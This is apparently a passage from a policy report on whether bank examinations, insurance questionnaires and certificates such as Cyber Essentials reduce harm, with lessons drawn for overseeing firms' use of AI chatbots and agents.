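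Federal and state examiners take turns leading the examinations of many state-chartered banks, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. The researchers used this rotation to separate cause from effect. Banks that happened to get the stricter examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis admitted more losses, paid smaller dividends and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average chance was 3.4%. Those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less.

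The researchers argue that the higher failure rate among banks under stricter examiners was a success for supervision, because supervisors were closing unviable banks before they could gamble with insured deposits. The disadvantage was that banks under stricter examiners also lent less, even in categories with relatively low default rates.

Not all research favours supervision. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine, whose cross-country work associated stronger supervisory powers with less bank development and more corruption in lending, except where political institutions were among the world's best. His work is about supervisors' powers, while the American studies are mostly about how much time supervisors spend and how strict they are. It is a good reason not to assume the American results apply everywhere.

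The research closest to management practice is by Granja and Leuz, who studied the closure of the federal agency that supervised savings and loan associations. According to Correia and colleagues, the study found that supervision prompted operational changes that corrected weaknesses in management and lending practices, and that lending increased. Examiners who review banks' use of AI hope for a similar result, in which a bank fixes its practices and can then do more.

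### How much depends on the examiner

The rotation between federal and state examiners also shows how differently they can judge the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was largest for the management rating, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

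State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no sign of corruption. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, so the leniency probably delayed fixing the banks' problems. The researchers also found some evidence of "window-dressing", in which banks improved their figures as a federal examination approached. Window-dressing could be easier with AI, since a bank can change a chatbot's settings much faster than it can replace its loans.

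Individual examiners differ too. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts*, studied banks that rotate among lead examiners, so that a tough examiner is no more likely to get a weak bank than a lenient one is. They estimated that in each examination, a healthy bank that deserves an overall rating of 2, the second best, has a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse just because of who the examiner is, which would bring extra scrutiny it doesn't deserve. It also has a 5% chance of getting a 1, which would bring less scrutiny than it should have.

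Banks that were assigned a tough examiner raised their capital and cut their lending for years. In states where ratings were hard to predict, banks also seemed to hold more capital and lend less in case they got a tough examiner.

One source of disagreement was the weight that examiners gave to their impression of management, which made up about half of the overall rating. AI examinations are likely to have the same problem, because much of what examiners ask about AI concerns oversight, accountability and testing. If a bank has never tested the kill switch on its payments agent, one examiner might see careless management, and another might see a minor gap at a well-run bank. If banks can't predict which view an examiner will take, some may avoid useful AI, such as better fraud detection.

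Replacing judgement with a formula would lose information, however, because the examiners' ratings predicted banks' future problems better than a simple formula did. *Weighted Noise* (2024), the paper's revised version, found that machine-learning models did better than examiners at narrow forecasting tasks, but it still recommends moderate limits on discretion rather than removing it. For AI, an agency could give several examiners the same bank's file, compare their conclusions, and decide how much an untested kill switch or an outdated inventory should count. The risk tiers in the state supervisors' guide might help with this.

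### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had $212 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its deposits came mainly from technology companies, and most exceeded the deposit insurance limit. The bank invested the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose, and customers withdrew their deposits. They took out more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion the next day.

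According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Some were MRAs and others were the more urgent matters requiring immediate attention. The table groups the Federal Reserve's list by subject.

| Subject | Open findings | Date of the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and security | 13 | June 2019 |
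| Vendors | 2 | February 2021 |
| Liquidity (having cash when depositors want it) | 6 | November 2021 |
| Interest rate models | 1 | November 2022 |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and capital | 3 | August 2021 |
| Trust services, sanctions and compliance monitoring | 3 | June 2022 |

Only 7 of the 31 findings, those on liquidity and interest rates, directly concerned the risks that brought the bank down. Almost half concerned technology, data, security and vendors, and any findings about AI would probably have been in this group.

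The bank was slow to fix problems partly because of its own incentives. The Fed concluded that the board put short-term profit first and often treated findings as a compliance exercise. Senior managers' pay depended on earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk.

Supervisors were also slow. They rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly noting weak risk management. They issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021, but some staff doubted they could reasonably lower a rating given in July. The first downgrade came in August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which a bank agrees to fix problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

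Examiners were most lenient about the bank's weak management of interest rate risk. They noticed it in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but at first raised it only in written advisories or spoken observations. They issued a matter requiring attention (MRA) in November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

### Too much process or too little force

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". In the witness's view, examiners already had enough tools and should have concentrated on the core financial risks, so neither tougher supervision nor more rules would fix the problem. The list of findings lends this some support, because a board with 31 problems to fix, 13 of them about technology, data and security, could easily lose sight of interest rates.

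The Fed put more emphasis on its supervisors' lack of force. Its staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Fed's inspector general put more blame on the supervisory staff and less on the change in policy.

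The problem was also older than the change in policy. The Federal Reserve noted in 2023 that its inspector general had reviewed 35 bank failures in 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted strongly enough in time. Such reviews cover only banks that failed, so they can't show how many others fixed their problems after an examiner complained. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that the OCC generally follows its procedures for escalating concerns. This is reassuring about the procedures, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors might also have thought they were being thorough enough.

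The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank spread their attention across too many subjects and used their weakest tool, the observation, on interest rates, one of the most dangerous. Those observations changed little. The new OCC and FDIC rule on MRAs should help with the first problem, but it could make the second worse by turning more MRAs into observations.

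The case also complicates the argument about examiners' judgement. In August 2022 examiners gave the bank an overall 3 because they rated its management 3, though they rated every other component 2 or better. Their impression of management was a better warning than the other ratings. The proposed change to bank ratings would probably have weakened that warning by removing management's extra weight.

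### What applies to AI

Silicon Valley Bank is again the best case for direct evidence on models. It had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk but not the real risk. It also adopted milder assumptions in its liquidity stress tests after failing them repeatedly. Examiners eventually called the interest rate simulations unreliable. In SR 11-7, issued more than eleven years earlier, regulators had told banks to have their models independently challenged.

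This one bank's case can't show whether examinations of models usually work, but a bank could do the same with AI. If its chatbot fails an accuracy test, it can improve the chatbot or choose easier questions. An examiner who asks only whether the chatbot passed won't know which it did. GAO reported in 2025 that some regulators had examined firms' use of AI, but that finding doesn't show what the examinations changed.

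The result most likely to hold for AI is that firms took more risk when supervisors went away, and less when supervisors spent more time with them. A study summarised in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference on bank regulation, found that examiners add private information to what is publicly known about a bank, and that on-site examinations make examiners' ratings more informative. Examiners may be especially useful where outsiders can see little. Investors can read a bank's accounts, but almost nobody outside the bank can see how its AI agents behave.

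The size of the effects is unlikely to carry over to AI. Examiners have judged loans for generations, and bad loans eventually show up as losses, but many AI failures never will. If a chatbot overstates a fee by $15 to 10,000 customers who then pay it, the bank earns an extra $150,000, which a researcher who measured only profits and bank failures would count as an improvement.

Time spent examining AI also leaves less time for examining other risks. The Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) estimated that when the Fed moved supervisors' time towards larger banks after 2008, risk rose on average across all banks. An agency that moves its best examiners from loans to chatbots might make banks less safe overall, even if the chatbots improve.

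Agencies could measure the effect of AI examinations themselves. An agency planning to examine AI at 200 similar banks over two years could choose at random which 100 go first. At the end of the first year, it could visit all 200 and ask staff to use the AI's kill switch while an examiner watches. If 60 of the examined banks and 40 of the others succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. The agency would have to keep the test secret until then, but some bankers in the second group would probably still hear what examiners had asked the first group and prepare for it, so the true effect could be larger than the gap.

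## Whether questionnaires and attestations reduce harm

Economists could measure the effect of bank supervision because old district boundaries and examination rules gave some banks more supervision than others, regardless of their financial health. The effect of insurance questionnaires is harder to measure because firms choose whether to buy cover and which insurer to approach, and many already have the controls they report. The evidence on questionnaires is therefore weaker, and scholars still disagree about whether insurers make their customers safer.

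### The argument over insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers can reduce the carelessness that insurance encourages, and sometimes regulate conduct better than governments do. Unlike a government inspector, an insurer earns more when there are fewer accidents, because it keeps the premium whether or not an accident happens. Competition adds another incentive, because an insurer that requires a worthwhile precaution can win customers by passing on part of the saving as a lower premium.

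In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers that send engineers to inspect landfills, and car insurers that pay for crash tests and often give a 20% discount to owners who install LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. They also defend insurers that accept applications on trust and investigate only after a claim. If 20 of an insurer's 1,000 customers claim each year and a thorough review costs $500, reviewing only those 20 costs $10,000, compared with $500,000 for reviewing everyone, and the other 980 still have a reason to tell the truth. They accept that an insurer could write vague questions on purpose to have an excuse for not paying, and would rely on the courts to punish this.

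The most direct evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from workers' compensation, which pays employees who are injured at work. When insurers tie an employer's premium to its own accident record, its workplaces seem to become safer, especially at larger firms. But these insurers see a large share of injuries because US states generally require the coverage and it pays regardless of fault, neither of which is true of AI insurance.

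Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites Abraham and Schwarcz as leading sceptics. They have collected cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. Sceptics also object to the usual baseline, which is losses after customers buy insurance rather than before. Suppose fires cost a warehouse owner $10,000 a year on average. Once insured, the owner grows careless and the average rises to $14,000, until the insurer insists on alarms and it falls to $11,000. The insurer can truthfully claim to have cut losses by $3,000, but they are still $1,000 higher than before the owner bought insurance. Sceptics think most of what insurers do about safety is like this, reducing extra losses that insurance itself caused.

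Trout replies that insurance can reduce harm below the original level if something other than insurance was already making firms careless. A common cause is that a firm can't pay for the harm it might do. Suppose a company with $2 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. Spending $100,000 on testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $250,000 of expected harm, but it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $10,000, because the company can't lose more than it owns. An insurer responsible for the full $50 million would insist on the testing.

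The company has no reason to buy that insurance, because even with the testing the premium would be at least $250,000 a year, and the company expects the loss it covers to cost it only $20,000. Trout therefore thinks governments would have to make developers of the most capable AI buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer owned by its customers. Trout works for AIUC and so has an interest in insurance mandates, although AIUC did not fund the research.

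Trout sees much less potential for insurers to reduce harm from small risks and from products that harm their own buyers, because customers already punish careless sellers. A furniture shop's chatbot poses this kind of risk. If Trout is right, the underwriters who question the shop can do less to reduce harm than an insurer of frontier developers could.

### What cyber insurers changed

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would spread good security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this hope has failed. A questionnaire can establish that a company encrypts its data, but not that it has set up the encryption properly. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so customers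 learn that better security won't lower their premiums.

*Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (Talesh, 2025) drew on eight industry conferences and 70 interviews with underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others. Insurers offered customers services to prevent attacks, such as staff training, vulnerability checks and breach-response rehearsals. Several interviewees said that under 10% of customers used them. If the services halved a user's risk and 10% of customers used them, the average risk would fall by only 5%.

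Some customers doubted the quality of the services. A security expert said that a $20,000 premium can't cover $120,000 worth of security. A risk manager worried that the insurer would use what it learned to fight a later claim, a reasonable fear given Columbia Casualty's complaint against Cottage Health. Other customers were too busy or didn't expect an attack. Insurers still kept adding services because their rivals did. A former broker counted more than eight services at one insurer and about six at another, and called them a great marketing tool.

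Customers did value the help they got after a breach from lawyers, forensic investigators and public relations firms. Talesh also cites 25 interviews by Baker and Shortland, who found that European kidnap insurers focused on containing extortion and American liability insurers on reducing liability. The American approach makes commercial sense given the legal costs of a breach. A 2015 study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff found that breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

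An insurer can reduce its own costs without reducing harm. If ransomware is costing a firm $40,000 a day, paying a $50,000 ransom can save the firm and its insurer money, but it also helps fund further attacks. Similarly, an insurer could reduce its losses by hiring lawyers to defeat claims from people whom an AI model wrongly refused a loan, without making those people any better off.

Some evidence favours insurers. *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place*, a study based on interviews and workshops with 96 professionals, found that the tighter market of the ransomware years raised the security insurers required before selling a policy. This fits with Talesh's findings, because a condition of cover reaches every applicant, whereas customers can ignore free advice. It also weakens Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about premiums, since insurers can influence applicants by refusing those with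 weak security, without offering a discount. But interviews can't show whether the stricter requirements reduced losses.

### Matching answers to claims

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compared clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents clients reported that led to no insured loss.

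For each question, the analysts divided the chance of a claim among firms that answered "no" by the chance among firms that answered "yes". A score of 2 means the "no" firms were twice as likely to have a claim.

| Control | Firms with the control | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Software that manages administrator rights on each computer | 35% | 2.92 |
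| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 |
| MFA for all remote logins | – | 1.25 |
| MFA for all administrator access | – | 0.85 |
| MFA for the most sensitive data and systems | – | 0.84 |
| All three kinds of MFA | – | 1.44 |

In its press release, Marsh McLennan (2023) described a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk. The scores show that a questionnaire can help an insurer predict claims, but some are hard to explain as effects of the controls.

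Fixing critical flaws quickly has a lower score than fixing high-severity flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. One possible reason is that only very well-organised firms try to fix high-severity flaws within a week. If so, an insurer can infer from a firm's answer how well organised it is, as well as how fast it fixes flaws.

The same problem affects hardening, which has by far the highest score. Suppose 1,000 firms answered and 5% of those with hardening had a claim. The 960 firms that said "yes" would have 48 claims, and the 40 that said "no" would have about 11. If four of those 11 firms had avoided a claim, the score would drop from 5.58 to about 3.5. A firm that lacks something 96% of its peers have is also probably neglecting other things.

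### Why safer firms can look worse

Firms that required MFA for their most sensitive data were about 19% more likely to have a claim than firms that didn't. Marsh McLennan concluded that MFA works only when a firm uses it everywhere. That could explain why partial MFA doesn't reduce claims, but not why firms that use it would have more of them.

The difference may be due to chance, or it may reflect which firms install MFA. In the invented example below, criminals attack large firms more often, and large firms are also more likely to have MFA.

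| | Firms with MFA | Their claims | Firms without MFA | Their claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 64 (8%) | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Small | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 68 (6.8%) | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) |

MFA cuts the risk by a third for both large and small firms. But in the bottom row, firms with MFA have more claims, and Marsh McLennan's method would give MFA a score of 0.71. Comparing firms of the same size would solve the problem here. In practice, firms also differ in ways that no form records, such as how much their managers worry about security.

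Good security can also reveal more incidents. Suppose 100 firms without monitoring software suffer ten break-ins and notice four, while 100 firms with it suffer six and notice all six. The monitored firms are safer but report 50% more break-ins. Reports of AI errors could easily show the same pattern, because a company that checks its chatbot's answers every week will find more errors than one that waits for complaints.

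If firms that answer "yes" on a questionnaire have fewer claims, an insurer can prefer them as customers without knowing why. But the reason matters to anyone who wants to make firms safer by requiring the control the answer refers to. If those firms have fewer claims because their managers are careful, making a careless firm buy the same software may achieve little.

### A certificate with 80% fewer claims

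Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is a government-backed attestation. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself against five groups of technical controls and a certification body verifies the assessment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates must be renewed every year.

In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Clark, announced in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme improved security. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government published the same day, reports 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data. The comparison was with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate, so differences in cover can't explain the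 gap, but differences between the organisations could.

The differences between certificate holders and other organisations could be large. According to The Record, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, under 1%, had a certificate in early 2024. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. Holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for the others. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. The evaluators suggest that holders may be more inclined towards security to begin with, or may be overconfident.

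The insurance figures don't show whether the scheme reduced claims, because certified organisations might have made fewer claims anyway. Suppose uncertified organisations make five claims per 100 policies and certified ones make one, which is 80% fewer. The scheme halved the certified organisations' claims if they would have made two without it, but had no effect on their claims if they would have made one anyway.

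The evidence for the controls themselves is better. In a 2015 study that the evaluators cite, the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, and none were mitigated without them. The controls can work where an organisation uses them, but the study doesn't show how many certificate holders have them in place.

Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found in its self-assessment for the basic Cyber Essentials certificate that it already had about 90% of what it needed. When it moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessment revealed faults, which it then fixed. This is one company's account, but both assessments covered the same firm, so a difference between careful and careless firms can't explain the result.

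Clark also told the audience that organisations have fewer incidents involving third parties when they require those third parties to be certified. The evaluators asked 315 users of the scheme whether they had noticed fewer incidents since using it to manage supply chain risks. Only 8% had, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say. Clark may have had other data.

A group of large banks and building societies, including Barclays and NatWest, agreed that day to explore a greater role for the certificate in checking suppliers. If a bank required the certificate from a random half of its suppliers first and compared the two halves' incidents, it could produce much better evidence of whether the certificate reduces incidents. An agency could do the same with AI examinations.

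### How a question turns into paperwork

Firms can end up with useless documents even if nobody lies. Talesh builds on the work of Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws. The laws were ambiguous about what employers had to do, so employers wrote policies and set up procedures. Managers interpreted these in ways that suited the business and weakened employees' protection. When employees sued, courts treated having procedures as evidence of fair treatment, without examining whether the procedures worked. An employer's idea of compliance could thus become part of what the law required.

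Talesh thinks something similar happened with cyber insurance. American privacy law is fragmented and often vague, so insurers and their security partners told customers what to do. Regulators and rating agencies then deferred to insurers' practices without evidence that they improved security. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that organisations with security tools still typically had "weak cyber hygiene practices".

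AI governance could go the same way. An underwriter might ask whether a company has an AI committee because the question is easy to ask and answer. Lawyers would then advise their clients to set one up. After a few years most companies would have a committee, and an examiner might regard a company without one as careless. All of this could happen without anyone finding out whether companies with committees have fewer AI failures.

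Seeking a certificate can also change an organisation's habits. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts in England, sought Cyber Essentials partly to set an example to its suppliers. It now installs security updates within 14 days of their release, and believes that multi-factor authentication has probably reduced successful attacks. The certificate also saves one of its managers from filling in security questionnaires that took up to four hours each.

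The judges Edelman studied saw an employer's procedures only when somebody sued. An examiner or insurer that returns every year has more chances to notice that a committee never changes anything, though whether it does depends on the questions it asks.

### What is known about AI

Nobody seems to have published an AI version of Marsh McLennan's study, which would match companies' answers about AI governance to their later claims or test results. The nearest figures come from surveys. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% had no access controls for their AI systems.

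How strongly the 97% figure supports access controls depends on how many of the other companies also lacked them. Suppose IBM had surveyed 1,000 companies. About 130 would have had a breach, 126 of them without access controls. If 97% of the remaining 870 also lacked access controls, the breach rate would be about the same with or without them. If only half of the 870 lacked them, the breach rate would be about 22% without access controls and 1% with them.

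An insurer could collect data on whether an AI control reduces claims, but it would need many customers. Suppose 2% of customers without the control make a claim each year, and the control halves the risk. With 5,000 customers, half of them with the control, the insurer would expect 50 claims a year from those without it and 25 from those with it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With 500 customers, it would expect five claims and two or three, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Insurers that sell specific AI cover may therefore have to pool their data or wait for years.

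Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will collect good data voluntarily, because a detailed incident report can help someone sue the policyholder. They want regulators to require companies to report AI harms and to audit and test their systems. The US government didn't pass a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff go too far in concluding that only regulation in advance can change how companies protect their AI, since insurers' experience with ransomware suggests that a condition of cover can change what customers do. But they are probably right that insurers won't learn which conditions to set without better incident data.

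### Signs that practice has changed

Until somebody collects that data, an examiner, underwriter or buyer can look for signs that a firm has changed what it does. The studies of cyber insurance and Cyber Essentials suggest five:

- **The control covers everything it should.** Firms with all three kinds of MFA had fewer claims, but two of the three showed no benefit alone.
- **People use it after the form has gone in.** Insurers advertised their prevention services widely, and fewer than 10% of customers used them.
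- **The firm does something it wasn't doing before.** A company that already had 90% of the controls gained at most the other 10% from its certificate.
- **An outsider has found a fault, and the firm has fixed it.** Marl's assessor found problems that its self-assessment had missed.
- **The firm would know if the control failed.** More than half of the organisations using Cyber Essentials to manage their suppliers couldn't say whether incidents had fallen.

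Suppose a distributor of kitchen equipment tells an underwriter that a person approves every payment, deletion and outside email by its AI agents. After a few more questions, the underwriter learns that the rule applies to only nine of the company's 12 agents. A software update added the other three. Such gaps are probably common, since 46% of technology managers in a 2024 survey that Talesh cites did not review major software updates.

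The nine agents made 6,000 requests last quarter. Staff approved all of them, usually within three seconds. When the company introduced the rule in January, eight months before the underwriter's form arrived, it stopped two agents from paying new suppliers. That was a real change, probably not made for the underwriter's benefit. No outsider has tested the approvals. The company learns about payment errors only when a supplier complains, so it would hear about missed payments but perhaps not about duplicate ones.

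The original answer is false for three agents. It is doubtful for the other nine because people who approve 6,000 requests in a row at that speed may not be reading them. The underwriter could still insure the company on condition that it extends the rule to all 12 agents and reconciles payments every month. The underwriter could also let staff skip approvals for payments under $200 so that they have time to read requests for larger ones.
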